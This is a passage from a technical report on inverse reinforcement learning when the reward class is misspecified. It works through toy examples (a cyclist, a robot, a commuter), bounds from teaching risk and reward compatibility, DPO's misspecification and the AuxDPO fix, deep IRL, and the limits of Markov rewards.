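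Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves limit theorems of this kind for misspecified models whose log-likelihood is concave, such as softmax choice with a linear reward. Misspecification also makes the width of the posterior unreliable. The review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that the posterior variance of a correct model matches the sampling variance of the estimate, and that misspecification breaks this match. The cyclist's actual speeds vary less than the fitted model implies (a variance of 0.311 instead of 0.649), so the estimate would vary between repeated samples with a standard deviation of only 0.86/√n. The posterior is therefore too wide here, though in other cases it is too narrow. Correcting the width would describe the spread more accurately, but the posterior would still be centred near −0.23.

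Some wrong assumptions do not cause this harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that Bayesian regression that assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors are not normal, because the member of the model closest to the truth still has the right curve. In the cycling example, however, the missing feature distorts the weight on speed, which is the quantity of interest.

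### The fit depends on what was recorded

Suppose the council sweeps the fast route on some mornings, and the observer pools all the records. The cyclist's tastes and the reward class stay the same. On swept mornings the cyclist averages a speed of 1.58, but the fit has to match the average over all mornings.

| Share of recorded mornings without glass | Fitted weight on speed |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.23 |
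| 21% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1 |

Two observers who record the same cyclist in different months could therefore disagree about whether the cyclist likes speed, and collecting more records in the same proportions would not settle it.

The inferred weight depends on the available routes as well as the conditions. If roadworks always close the fast route, the observer compares only the slow and middle routes and infers the correct weight of 1. If the slow route is closed instead, the cyclist chooses between rewards of 1 and −1, and the observer infers −2. If the middle route is closed, the observer infers −0.5.

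In problems with many steps, the demonstrator's policy partly determines which states the data cover. If the reward class has a single weight, on staying in the yard, the robot's choices at the dock imply a weight of 0.89, as before, and its choices in the yard imply 2. Fitting equal numbers of records from both places gives about 1.41. This disagreement is harmless because every positive weight ranks the policies the same way. The cyclist's weight, however, changes sign, which reverses the ranking. An observer who knows only that the fit varies between samples can't tell how much harm this does without checking whether the ranking also varies.

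### Limits on the damage to imitation

Feature matching, the approach of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004), has guarantees when the goal is only to imitate the demonstrator. The learner looks for a policy whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's.

If the true reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return, whatever the weights are. The learner doesn't need to find the right weights. If the true reward is only close to linear, we can write it as

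R⋆(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + δ(s, a), with |δ(s, a)| ≤ e everywhere

When the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, the linear part contributes the same amount to both returns. The remainder can give the demonstrator at most e per step and the learner at least −e per step. Adding up the discounted steps gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

If the match is only approximate, the bound grows by the length of w times the mismatch. The bound holds for any w within e of the truth, so we can use the closest one. We can also add a constant to the class without loosening the bound, since a constant reward doesn't change how policies compare.

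The robot example shows that this bound can be exact. If the robot's reward class has only the feature for staying in the yard, the closest reward, with a constant of −0.5, is wrong by at most e = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 10. If the demonstrator waits at the dock, a learner that shuttles back and forth matches the demonstrator's feature expectations but earns a return exactly 10 lower. If the demonstrator drives out and works, no other policy spends as much time in the yard, so the learner has to copy the demonstrator and loses nothing. The bound is 10 in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the demonstrator did.

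For the cyclist, the closest speed-only reward is wrong by 0.75, and the bound for a single step is 1.5. A policy that matches the cyclist's mean speed of 0.845 can take the fast route between 0% and 42% of the time, so its true reward ranges from 0.845 down to −0.42. The cyclist averages a true reward of 0.575, which makes the worst loss about 1.0. The maximum-likelihood policy has a true reward of 0.07.

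The guarantee doesn't cover a planner that maximises the fitted reward. Such a planner takes the slow route every day, so its mean speed is 0, which doesn't match the cyclist's. The guarantee also fails when the roads change. After the council sweeps them, a policy that keeps the old mean speed still earns 0.845, while the cyclist's reward rises to 1.58.

### Teaching risk

The size of e measures how far the true reward is from the class, but does not take into account which differences between policies a learner might overlook. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define a quantity that does. In their setting the true reward is linear in features that the teacher knows, with a weight vector w⋆ of length 1. The learner observes only Aφ, where A is a matrix that may drop some features or mix them together. The teaching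 risk is

ρ = max ⟨w⋆, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v in this definition is a direction in which two policies can differ without the learner detecting it. The risk is the most the true reward can change per unit of movement in such a direction. The risk lies between 0 and 1, and if it is 0, the features the learner lacks are irrelevant to the true reward.

When the learner matches the demonstrator in its own features, the loss is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature vectors. Haug and colleagues extend this to a learner whose match is off by less than ε:

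loss < ε / σ(A) + ρ × diam

Here diam is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a unit vector perpendicular to the hidden directions. If a learner's features barely reflect a relevant difference, σ(A) is small, and even a small matching error can lead to a large loss of true reward.

For the robot, the true weights are 1 and −1, so ρ is about 0.71 when the learner doesn't observe driving. In the original reward units, the bound for an exact match is 12.7, not far above the worst possible loss of 10. For the cyclist, ρ is 0.95 and the bound is 6.7, which is uninformative because the best and worst routes differ by only 2.

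Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The teaching risk is 1, the worst possible value. The optimal policy moves to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image, which does the same on the left, spends just as much time in the middle cell, so a learner that matches the teacher on that feature may end up with the lowest rewards. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a suboptimal policy that goes to the middle and then alternates between that cell and the one to its right, because the mirror image of this policy earns more than the mirror image of the optimal one.

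Haug and colleagues also tested the bound on a 20 × 20 grid with 100 true features, giving learners random matrices with 1 to 100 rows. The learners' performance varied less as the risk fell, as the theory predicts. But many learners with a high risk did well anyway, especially when the discount factor was large, because a learner that gives enough weight to later rewards needs to recognise only some rewarding place, even a distant one. They call the bound overly conservative in general. The bound is more useful for judging which missing features are dangerous than for predicting the loss.

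They conclude in Proposition 1 that if the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment this set is a polytope, and an optimal policy at a corner can remain optimal when the reward changes direction. The robot is a counterexample without the smoothness assumption, since its risk is 0.71 but its optimal policy is also optimal under the free-travel reward. The proposition therefore does not guarantee that a missing feature will show up in optimal behaviour.

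### When the algorithm assumes optimality

An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour looks for the feasible set rather than fitting choice probabilities. The feasible set contains every reward in the class under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. If the class lacks the true reward, this set may contain no useful rewards.

Suppose the cyclist stops making mistakes and takes the middle route every morning. A positive weight on speed makes the fast route best, and a negative weight makes the slow route best. Only the zero reward makes the middle route optimal. Many algorithms rule out the zero reward by fixing the length of the weight vector, which leaves the feasible set empty.

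Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one. They define the (non)compatibility of a reward r with the demonstrator as

C(r) = max over π of J(π, r) − J(π_E, r)

which is the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return if r is its reward. The feasible set contains the rewards for which C is zero. In their example an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has C = 0.01. If the muffin's reward is 0 instead, C is 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards, though the first is nearly right about the muffin.

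The graded measure, C, is also much less sensitive to isolated deviations by the expert. Lazzati and colleagues construct a problem with many states, two actions in each, and a single feature that marks the first action. Every non-negative weight is feasible if the expert takes the first action everywhere, but only a weight of zero is feasible if it deviates in even one state. To identify the feasible set, an algorithm must therefore check the expert's choice in every state. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and a weight of 1, the same deviation raises C by only 0.001. The number of demonstrations their algorithm needs to estimate C grows with the number of features instead of the number of states.

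For the cyclist who always takes the middle route, however, the graded measure doesn't help choose between w = 1 and w = −1. With w = 1, the best return is 2 and the cyclist gets 1, so C is 1. With w = −1, the best return is 0 and the cyclist gets −1, so C is also 1. In Lazzati and colleagues' formulation, the algorithm accepts a reward if C is at or below a threshold. A threshold below 1 rejects both weights, and a threshold of 1 or more accepts both. Shrinking the weight from 1 to 0.01 shrinks C to 0.01 without making the reward more informative, so comparisons make sense only between rewards on a common scale.

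The second theorem of Haug and colleagues bounds the same quantity. It states that some reward of unit length in the learner's features has a (non)compatibility of at most

diam × ‖A‖ × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a unit vector. If the teaching risk is small, a truly optimal demonstrator therefore looks nearly optimal under some reward that the learner can express. A demonstrator can also look nearly optimal under a reward that is badly wrong about everything it didn't do. Lazzati and colleagues show this with a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and 0 for the cake, which has the same C as the reward that puts the cake first. They consider this reasonable, because the expert's choice reveals nothing about how it ranks the other two dishes. For an observer who wants to know the ranking, it is still a serious limitation.

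Coverage matters here too, because C depends on the best available policy, which may pass through states missing from the data. Lazzati and colleagues describe an expert that always takes one action at the start, while the other action leads either to the same state or to a more rewarding one. For one particular reward, C = 0 in the first case and C = 1 in the second. If the data come only from policies that never try the other action, it is impossible to tell which case holds, however much data there is. They propose reporting the lowest and highest values of C over all dynamics that agree with the data.

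### When the policy class fixes the reward class

A reward class can be restricted even though nobody chose its features. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for fine-tuning language models, is an example. Its data are human comparisons between pairs of responses, so it learns from stated preferences instead of demonstrations, but the statistical problem is the same. The usual alternative, two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn that reward without moving far from its starting policy π₀. DPO skips the reward model and assigns each response the implicit reward

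r_θ(a) = β log(π_θ(a) / π₀(a))

where θ stands for the model's parameters and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting policy. (This β is not the one in Boltzmann rationality.) The reward class therefore consists of the implicit rewards of the policies that the network can represent.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the member of this class whose predicted preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. They relate the problem to White's 1982 work on misspecified statistical models, in which estimates can be arbitrary and depend on the distribution of the data.

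Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising the first response's reward always lowers the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits their true difference of 1 and settles near βθ = 1. The implicit rewards are then 1, −1 and 0, which ranks the second response last even though it is the best. With β = 10, the probability of the best response drops from 33% to 30%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.97. These changes are small because a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, but they occur even though the comparisons contain no errors beyond the randomness that DPO's preference model assumes.

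If most comparisons are between the first and second responses, βθ is near −0.5 and the best response ranks first. Equal numbers of all three pairs also give βθ the right sign, with a value of about −0.43. βθ becomes positive once comparisons between the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. The cyclist example has the same problem, with open and closed routes instead of pairs of responses.

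Two-stage RLHF does better here if its reward model is accurate. It optimises the same one-parameter policy, but against the true rewards, and for large β it reaches βθ = −0.5 regardless of how often each pair appeared. More generally, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, both methods recover the optimal policy when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. A performance gap opens when either class is too small.

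Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a repair that adds a free number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. AuxDPO constrains these numbers so that, near the starting policy, they don't change the direction in which RLHF would move the parameters. In the example, the constraint makes the numbers for the first two responses equal. The true rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus added numbers of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The enlarged class contains the true reward, and θ reaches the value RLHF would give it, as long as the comparisons link all three responses.

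On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the language model Llama 3.1 8B began at 25.4% accuracy. After training on a separate general preference dataset, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on preferences built from the benchmark's own questions, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. We would expect AuxDPO to do better if the restricted reward class had been limiting DPO. But the results don't isolate that cause, because AuxDPO also adds trainable numbers and a penalty term, and the theory behind it covers only small movements away from the starting policy.

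## When a richer reward class removes the problem

AuxDPO repairs a reward class by adding free parameters. In a finite environment, an observer can go further and use a tabular class, which allows a separate reward for each state-action pair. Under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, this class contains a reward that predicts the observed policy exactly, as long as the policy gives every action a positive probability. If the behavioural model is also correct and the observer knows the policy in every state, this reward is order-equivalent to the true one. Enlarging the class then removes the error completely, at least in the environment where the behaviour was demonstrated.

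### A reward for every policy

Under maximum causal entropy, the reward that explains a policy π is the entropy weight α (often called the temperature) times the log of each action's probability:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

To check this, suppose that the soft Q-function equals this reward. The soft value of a state is then

α log Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s, b) / α) = α log Σ_b π(b | s) = α log 1 = 0

Every state has value zero, so future states add nothing and the soft Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward, as supposed. Skalse and Abate note that the recursion for the soft Q-function has only one solution, so this must be it. The softmax of Qˢ/α then gives back π. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) derives the same result with α = 1 and calls the log-probability a pseudo-reward.

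Boltzmann rationality needs a small change, because the value of a state is now its largest Q-value. Dividing each probability by the largest one in the same state makes that value zero:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log( π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s) )

The most likely action in each state gets a reward of 0, and the others get negative rewards. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, so Q⋆ equals R, and the softmax of βR is π.

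For the robot with α = 1 and β = 1, the two formulas give the following rewards.

| | True reward | From the maximum-causal-entropy policy | From the Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at dock | 0 | −0.88 | −0.80 |
| Drive out | −1 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Stay in yard | 1 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Drive back | −1 | −3.39 | −3.80 |
| Return: drive out, then work | 8 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Return: wait forever | 0 | −8.84 | −8 |
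| Return: shuttle forever | −10 | −18.84 | −18 |

Both rewards are potential-shaped versions of the true reward, so they rank policies correctly. One uses the soft value of each place as the potential (8.84 at the dock and 10.34 in the yard), and the other uses the optimal value (8 and 10).

The same holds for any true reward, because a full policy under either model determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The optimality model gives no such guarantee, no matter how rich the reward class is.

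Neither formula uses the dynamics or the discount factor, so an observer who knows only the policy can write down an order-equivalent reward. As with any shaped reward, the equivalence may fail in a new environment.

### States and actions missing from the data

The formulas require the policy in every state. Suppose the observer records the entropy-maximising robot only at the dock, where it drives out with probability 0.59. The observer can assume any behaviour in the yard, and the formulas will give a reward that perfectly predicts the robot's behaviour at the dock.

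If the observer assumes the agent chooses between the two yard actions by coin flip, both get a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69. Working then has a return of −6.8, waiting −8.8 and shuttling −6.1. This reward ranks shuttling first, although the true reward ranks it last. More recordings at the dock would not help the observer choose between assumptions about the yard, because a tabular class has separate reward values for the yard and the dock.

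Actions that the agent never takes cause a similar problem. The log of zero is minus infinity, so no finite reward gives an action a probability of exactly zero under either model. Van der Laan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every action's probability is above some positive bound, and they make a similar assumption about how often each state occurs.

### The cost in data

A rare action makes the estimated reward unreliable even when its true probability is positive. The entropy-maximising robot drives back from the yard only 3.4% of the time. In ten recorded decisions there, the observer has a 71% chance of never seeing it drive back, in which case the estimated reward for driving back is minus infinity. With 100 decisions, that chance falls to about 3%, but the estimated log-odds of staying (true value 3.35) still have a standard error of about 0.55. The standard error for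 the log-odds of driving out is 0.20 after 100 decisions at the dock.

A small reward class has fewer parameters to estimate, so until there is enough data it can predict better than a richer class, even when it is wrong. In a large sample of N choices, each free parameter adds about 1/(2N) to the expected KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities. For the cyclist's three routes, a reward table has two effective parameters, since only differences between rewards matter, and the speed-only class has one. The table is therefore expected to predict better when the speed-only class's misfit, measured as KL divergence, is greater than about 1/(2N).

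With the original glass penalty of 3, the misfit is 0.248 per choice, and the table predicts better after a few mornings. With a penalty of 0.2, the best speed-only weight is 0.87 instead of 1, it ranks the routes correctly, and the misfit is only about 0.0008. The observer would then need about 650 mornings before the table predicted better on average. Whether a richer class improves predictions therefore depends on the size of the effect the smaller class omits and on the amount of data.

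### A perfect fit is weak evidence

A tabular reward has as many effective parameters as the policy, so a perfect fit leaves nothing with which to test the behavioural model.

A robot with a broken controller might drive with probability 0.9 wherever it is. Under maximum causal entropy, a tabular reward class fits this behaviour perfectly, with a reward of log 0.9 for driving and log 0.1 for staying. The observer would then mistake the fault for a preference for driving. A restricted class with only a weight on staying in the yard could not fit the same data, because any nonzero weight predicts different rates of staying in the yard and at the dock, and a weight of zero predicts that the robot drives with probability 0.5 in both places. That misfit would at least have alerted the observer to a problem.

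A tabular class becomes testable if the observer watches the same agent in several environments, as with the two lotteries.

### Knowing the reward is not enough to imitate

The guarantee for tabular classes assumes that the observer already knows the policy in every state. The construction in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* shows how slow imitation can be without that knowledge, even though its reward class contains only the true reward. The learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, but it doesn't know the dynamics or see the rewards it earns.

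Each episode has two steps and begins in one of X + 1 start states. One of them is common, with probability 1 − 4ε, and the other X are rare, with probability 4ε/X each. In every start state, one of the learner's two actions leads to a final state with reward 1 and the other leads to a final state with reward 0. For each rare start state, a hidden bit determines which action leads to reward 1. The learner has the exact reward of every final state, but these rewards don't determine which action leads to which final state.

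One visit to a start state is enough to reveal its bit, either through the expert's answer or through the result of trying an action. Without a visit, the data contain no information about that bit, and when the bits are random any choice is wrong half the time. A rare state remains unvisited after n episodes with probability (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ. Averaged over the possible bits, the learner's expected loss is therefore at least

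X × (4ε/X) × ½ × (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ = 2ε (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ

If n is below X/(8ε), the last factor is above one half and the loss is above ε. So for at least one arrangement of the bits, the learner needs at least X/(8ε) episodes. With 1,000 rare states and a target loss of 0.01, this is 12,500 episodes. A learner that guesses at random in unvisited states would need about 17,300.

The difficulty disappears if the learner knows the dynamics, since it can then plan with the known reward and needs no demonstrations. The paper makes this point about language models that write out their reasoning. Each new token extends the text, so the dynamics are known and the bound doesn't apply. The theorem therefore matters for robots and other agents in unfamiliar environments, where an engineer who has found the right reward class may still need data on rare situations.

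The paper proposes representing the expert's value function, Q, instead of the reward. The value function does show which action is good in each start state. The paper's algorithm, OVI, queries the expert in states the learner visits, and the number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the size of the value class. The lower bound still holds, because a value class that covers every arrangement of the hidden bits has at least 2^X members, so the logarithm of its size grows at least in proportion to X.

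In experiments on four simulated control tasks, the expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Two methods that copy the expert's actions directly did well with 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did better than both at every size, on average over 50 random seeds. The expert's values may therefore be easier for small learners to represent than its actions, although these experiments did not test reward classes.

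### Richer classes for large environments

When an environment has too many states to list a separate reward for each in a table, a richer class means a more flexible function of the features. Data from one state then also help estimate the rewards of similar states. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) describes earlier methods.

One approach is to build new features from old ones. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) and later Choi and Kim (2013) used logical conjunctions, features that equal 1 only when several simpler conditions all hold. Suppose a place is good if it is near both a red and a blue object, bad if it is near only a red one, and neutral otherwise. Let a equal 1 near red and b equal 1 near blue. No weights on a and b alone produce these rewards, because the neutral reward near blue alone forces b's weight to be zero, and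 then places near both objects get the same reward as places near only red. Adding the conjunction ab makes the reward expressible as −a + 2ab.

Levine and colleagues (2011) used Gaussian processes, which assume that similar inputs have similar rewards. The algorithm learns rewards at a set of support points and predicts the reward elsewhere by combining them, with weights that depend on a measure of similarity called a kernel. This can approximate complicated rewards, but they need many support points, and each prediction takes more computation as the number of points grows.

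Wulfmeier and colleagues instead used a neural network that maps the features of a state to a reward. At each training step, their algorithm computes the rewards, finds the corresponding maximum-entropy policy, and works out how often that policy would visit each state. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's parameters θ is

Σ_s (μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s)) × ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ

where μ_D(s) is the demonstrator's visit count for state s and μ_θ(s) is the model's expected count. Standard backpropagation computes the last factor.

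If the reward is linear, the last factor in this formula is the feature vector, and training stops when the feature averages match, as in the previous section. If each state has its own free parameter, training stops only when the visit counts match in every state. A flexible network lies between these extremes.

The paper compared the methods on two simulated benchmarks. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions, so the demonstrators did not exactly follow the maximum-entropy model. The score was the true reward lost by planning with the learnt reward, both on the training map and on new random maps.

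Objectworld is a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects. A cell has positive reward if it is within distance 3 of one colour and distance 2 of another, negative reward if only the first condition holds, and zero reward otherwise. The linear method captured this reward poorly. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network performed similarly with more. The network overfitted slightly more when the researchers added irrelevant colours.

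In Binaryworld, every cell is randomly red or blue, and the features are the colours of the nine cells in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If the colours are equally likely and the nonzero rewards are 1 and −1, the least-squares linear fit subtracts about 0.11 for each blue cell and explains only about 5% of the variance in the reward. It ranks an all-red neighbourhood highest, although the true reward there is 0.

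The network did best on this benchmark. The Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards, but neighbourhoods with four and five blue cells can differ in a single cell and have opposite rewards, so it needed more demonstrations. With 128 demonstrations, its reconstructed reward was too smooth, while the network's was highly accurate. Choi and Kim's method also did poorly because, as Wulfmeier and colleagues explain, it would need 512 conjunctions, one for each possible pattern of colours.

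The true reward could also have been expressed exactly by a much smaller class built from ten features, one indicating each possible number of blue cells from zero to nine. The network's advantage was that nobody had to know in advance that the count mattered.

A five-layer network given the raw map, without precomputed distances or neighbourhoods, needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the network with ideal features. These results show that flexible classes can find complicated rewards when the inputs contain the relevant information. In both benchmarks, however, the true reward depended only on the state. Human demonstrators' true rewards are unknown and may depend on more than the state, so the results are weaker evidence about them.

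*Watch This* (2016) applied the method to path planning in urban environments, with sensor measurements as the network's input. Computing visit counts exactly requires a model of the environment and repeated planning. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's guided cost learning (2016) also trained a neural network, but used policy optimisation instead of exact planning. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* points out that such methods can still be resource-intensive, because the algorithm has to update the policy every time the learnt reward changes.

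### Estimators from economics

Economists study the same inference problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their standard model, the agent is optimal, but in each period every action's value includes a random shock that only the agent sees. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as under maximum causal entropy. An economist would therefore describe the robot's occasional drive back to the dock as a response to something unobserved, while an IRL researcher might call it a mistake or a taste for unpredictability. These explanations predict the same choices, so we cannot tell from the data which is right.

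Classical methods, such as those of Rust (1987) and of Hotz and Miller (1993), provide confidence intervals but assume a reward with a fixed set of parameters. If that reward class is too small, the estimates can be biased and the intervals invalid. Flexible IRL methods avoid this restriction but usually don't provide valid intervals. Van der Laan and colleagues use a nonparametric reward and provide confidence intervals for quantities that depend on it.

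The method starts with the log-probability reward. For the robot, the true returns of working and waiting differ by 8, and the log-probability reward gives the same difference, −0.84 − (−8.84) = 8. An analyst who knows the policy and the dynamics can therefore compare any two policies without choosing among the equivalent rewards.

To say what a single action is worth, the analyst needs a normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy ν. If this average is zero, the normalised reward is

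R_ν(s, a) = Q^ν(s, a) − V^ν(s)

where Q^ν and V^ν are the values of following ν when the reward is log π. Suppose the reference policy always stays put. The robot's normalised reward is then 0 for staying, 8 for driving out and −11 for driving back, which is the shaped reward from the start of this report. If the analyst happens to know that staying at the dock is worth 0 and driving back costs 1, fixing those two numbers instead recovers the true reward exactly.

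The normalisation changes what the robot appears to like, so anyone who wants to interpret the individual rewards needs to justify setting an outside option's reward to zero, as economists commonly do.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the policy and the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does this with a classifier for the policy, followed by regressions that select one reward. Plugging flexible estimates directly into a formula can leave too much bias for valid confidence intervals, because machine-learning methods reduce variance by introducing some bias. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction that removes the leading part of this error. With n recorded runs, the errors in their estimates of policy values shrink like 1/√n and are approximately normal, even though the reward itself may be harder to estimate.

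These guarantees hold for large samples and require the policy and dynamics estimates to converge fast enough. They also assume a known discount factor and the softmax choice rule. A 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt uses reinforcement-learning techniques to estimate the long-run terms but keeps a reward with finitely many parameters. It can therefore handle complicated dynamics, but its reward class can still be too small to express the true reward.

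### Flexible functions of the wrong inputs

A more flexible reward function does not add information to its inputs. Suppose the cyclist's observer replaces the single weight on speed with a neural network, but still has no input for glass. Each route has a different speed, so the network can learn a reward of 0 for the slow speed, 1 for the middle and −1 for the fast. This reward predicts the cyclist's choices perfectly and equals the true reward on all three routes, so the misfit seen with the linear reward disappears.

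When the council sweeps the roads, the fast route has the same speed as before, so the network still gives it −1 and predicts that the cyclist will take it 9% of the time. The cyclist actually takes it 67% of the time.

Training the network on records from mornings with and without glass doesn't solve the problem. If half the mornings are swept, the network matches the average choices and learns rewards of 0, 1 and 0.81. It then predicts the fast route on 38% of all mornings, which is far too high when there is glass and far too low when there isn't. Adding the missing column would let a linear reward with two weights get both cases right.

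## Goals that no Markov reward function can express

A tabular class needs no features, but every reward in it is Markov, which means the reward for a transition does not depend on what happened before it. Some goals depend on the order of events, and even the full table cannot express them.

Suppose an agent has a single state and two actions, left and right, and the goal is to alternate between them. The agent earns 1 whenever its action differs from the previous one, so the first action earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, always alternating has a return of 9, tossing a coin at every step averages 4.5, and always going left earns 0.

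An observer with a tabular reward class fits only two numbers, one for each action. The agent goes left half the time, so the best fit gives both actions the same reward, and the observer concludes that the agent is indifferent between them. A planner given this reward may go left forever, which is optimal under the inferred reward but fails the goal.

The observer can easily miss the error, because the likelihood of a memoryless model depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, while the evidence against indifference is in the order of the actions. An agent that chose each action by a fair coin flip would alternate perfectly over ten steps with probability 1/512. If the observer adds the last action to the state, the reward table has separate entries for going right after left and going right after right, so it can express the goal exactly.

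### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study which tasks a Markov reward can express when the dynamics and the discount factor are fixed. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give all of them the same expected return and every other policy a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
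- A partial ordering of policies. Expected returns must agree with every comparison in the ordering.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The discounted sums of rewards along the trajectories must agree with it.

The paper considers only deterministic policies, and proves that each kind of task includes some examples that no Markov reward can express. Its main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

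A commuter who likes round trips has this goal. Every morning the commuter leaves home by the bridge or the tunnel, and every evening returns by one of them. The commuter doesn't mind which route comes first, but wants to come back a different way. Let h_B and h_T be the rewards for leaving home by the bridge and by the tunnel, and w_B and w_T the rewards for leaving work. Starting from home, going out by the bridge and back by the tunnel has the return

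J(B, T) = (h_B + γ w_T) / (1 − γ²)

The other three policies have returns of the same form. Adding up the returns of the two acceptable policies gives

J(B, T) + J(T, B) = (h_B + h_T + γ w_B + γ w_T) / (1 − γ²) = J(B, B) + J(T, T)

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be greater than the right. So no Markov reward can express the goal, even in the looser version. The same sums are equal for a single day, so the argument also applies to orderings of two-trip trajectories. It applies to orderings of policies too, since a set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two ranks.

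The looser version helps with some tasks. If the commuter only wants to avoid using the tunnel both ways, three policies are acceptable. Giving those three equal returns forces the fourth to have the same return, so the strict version fails. A reward of 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel satisfies the looser version.

An observer may not notice that the fitted reward is wrong. If the commuter happens to go out by the bridge and back by the tunnel every day, a reward table can fit this behaviour with a preference for the bridge in the morning and the tunnel in the evening. But when roadworks close the bridge in the mornings, the commuter goes out by the tunnel and back by the bridge, while the fitted reward predicts the tunnel both ways.

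Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a general criterion for sets of optimal policies. A set contains exactly the optimal policies of some Markov reward if and only if we can list allowed actions for each state so that the set consists of all policies that use only those actions. A policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is therefore also optimal. This rules out "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because a policy that goes north in some cells and east in others would also be optimal. It also means that no Markov reward can make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A single deterministic policy always meets the criterion, which is why a table could fit the commuter's usual route.

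### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A policy's expected return is linear in the rewards, so the requirements on a reward are linear equations and inequalities, which a linear programme can solve.

The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have equal returns. Each must also have a return higher, by a margin ε, than every unacceptable policy that differs from it in exactly one state. The algorithm maximises ε, and a suitable reward exists if the maximum is positive. For the commuter, those unacceptable policies are the two that use the same route both ways, and the equation above shows that ε cannot be positive.

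Checking only the neighbours is enough because we can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each of which changes the action in one state. The constraints ensure that the optimal policy is acceptable, so the last unacceptable policy in the series is a neighbour of an acceptable one. That neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy, and the original policy is no better than the neighbour. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has only 20 neighbours.

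The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the task description, though a full ordering of policies can be exponentially long. It works only if rewards can take any real value. If a designer allows only finitely many values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward function. More sets were expressible under the looser version, and the expressible share fell as the policies in a set became more different from each other.

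We can calculate one such rate exactly using the criterion from Skalse and Abate. If the agent can reach every state, two deterministic policies can be the only optimal ones if and only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, each policy has 80 alternatives, 8 of which differ from it in one state, so a random pair is expressible with probability 10%.

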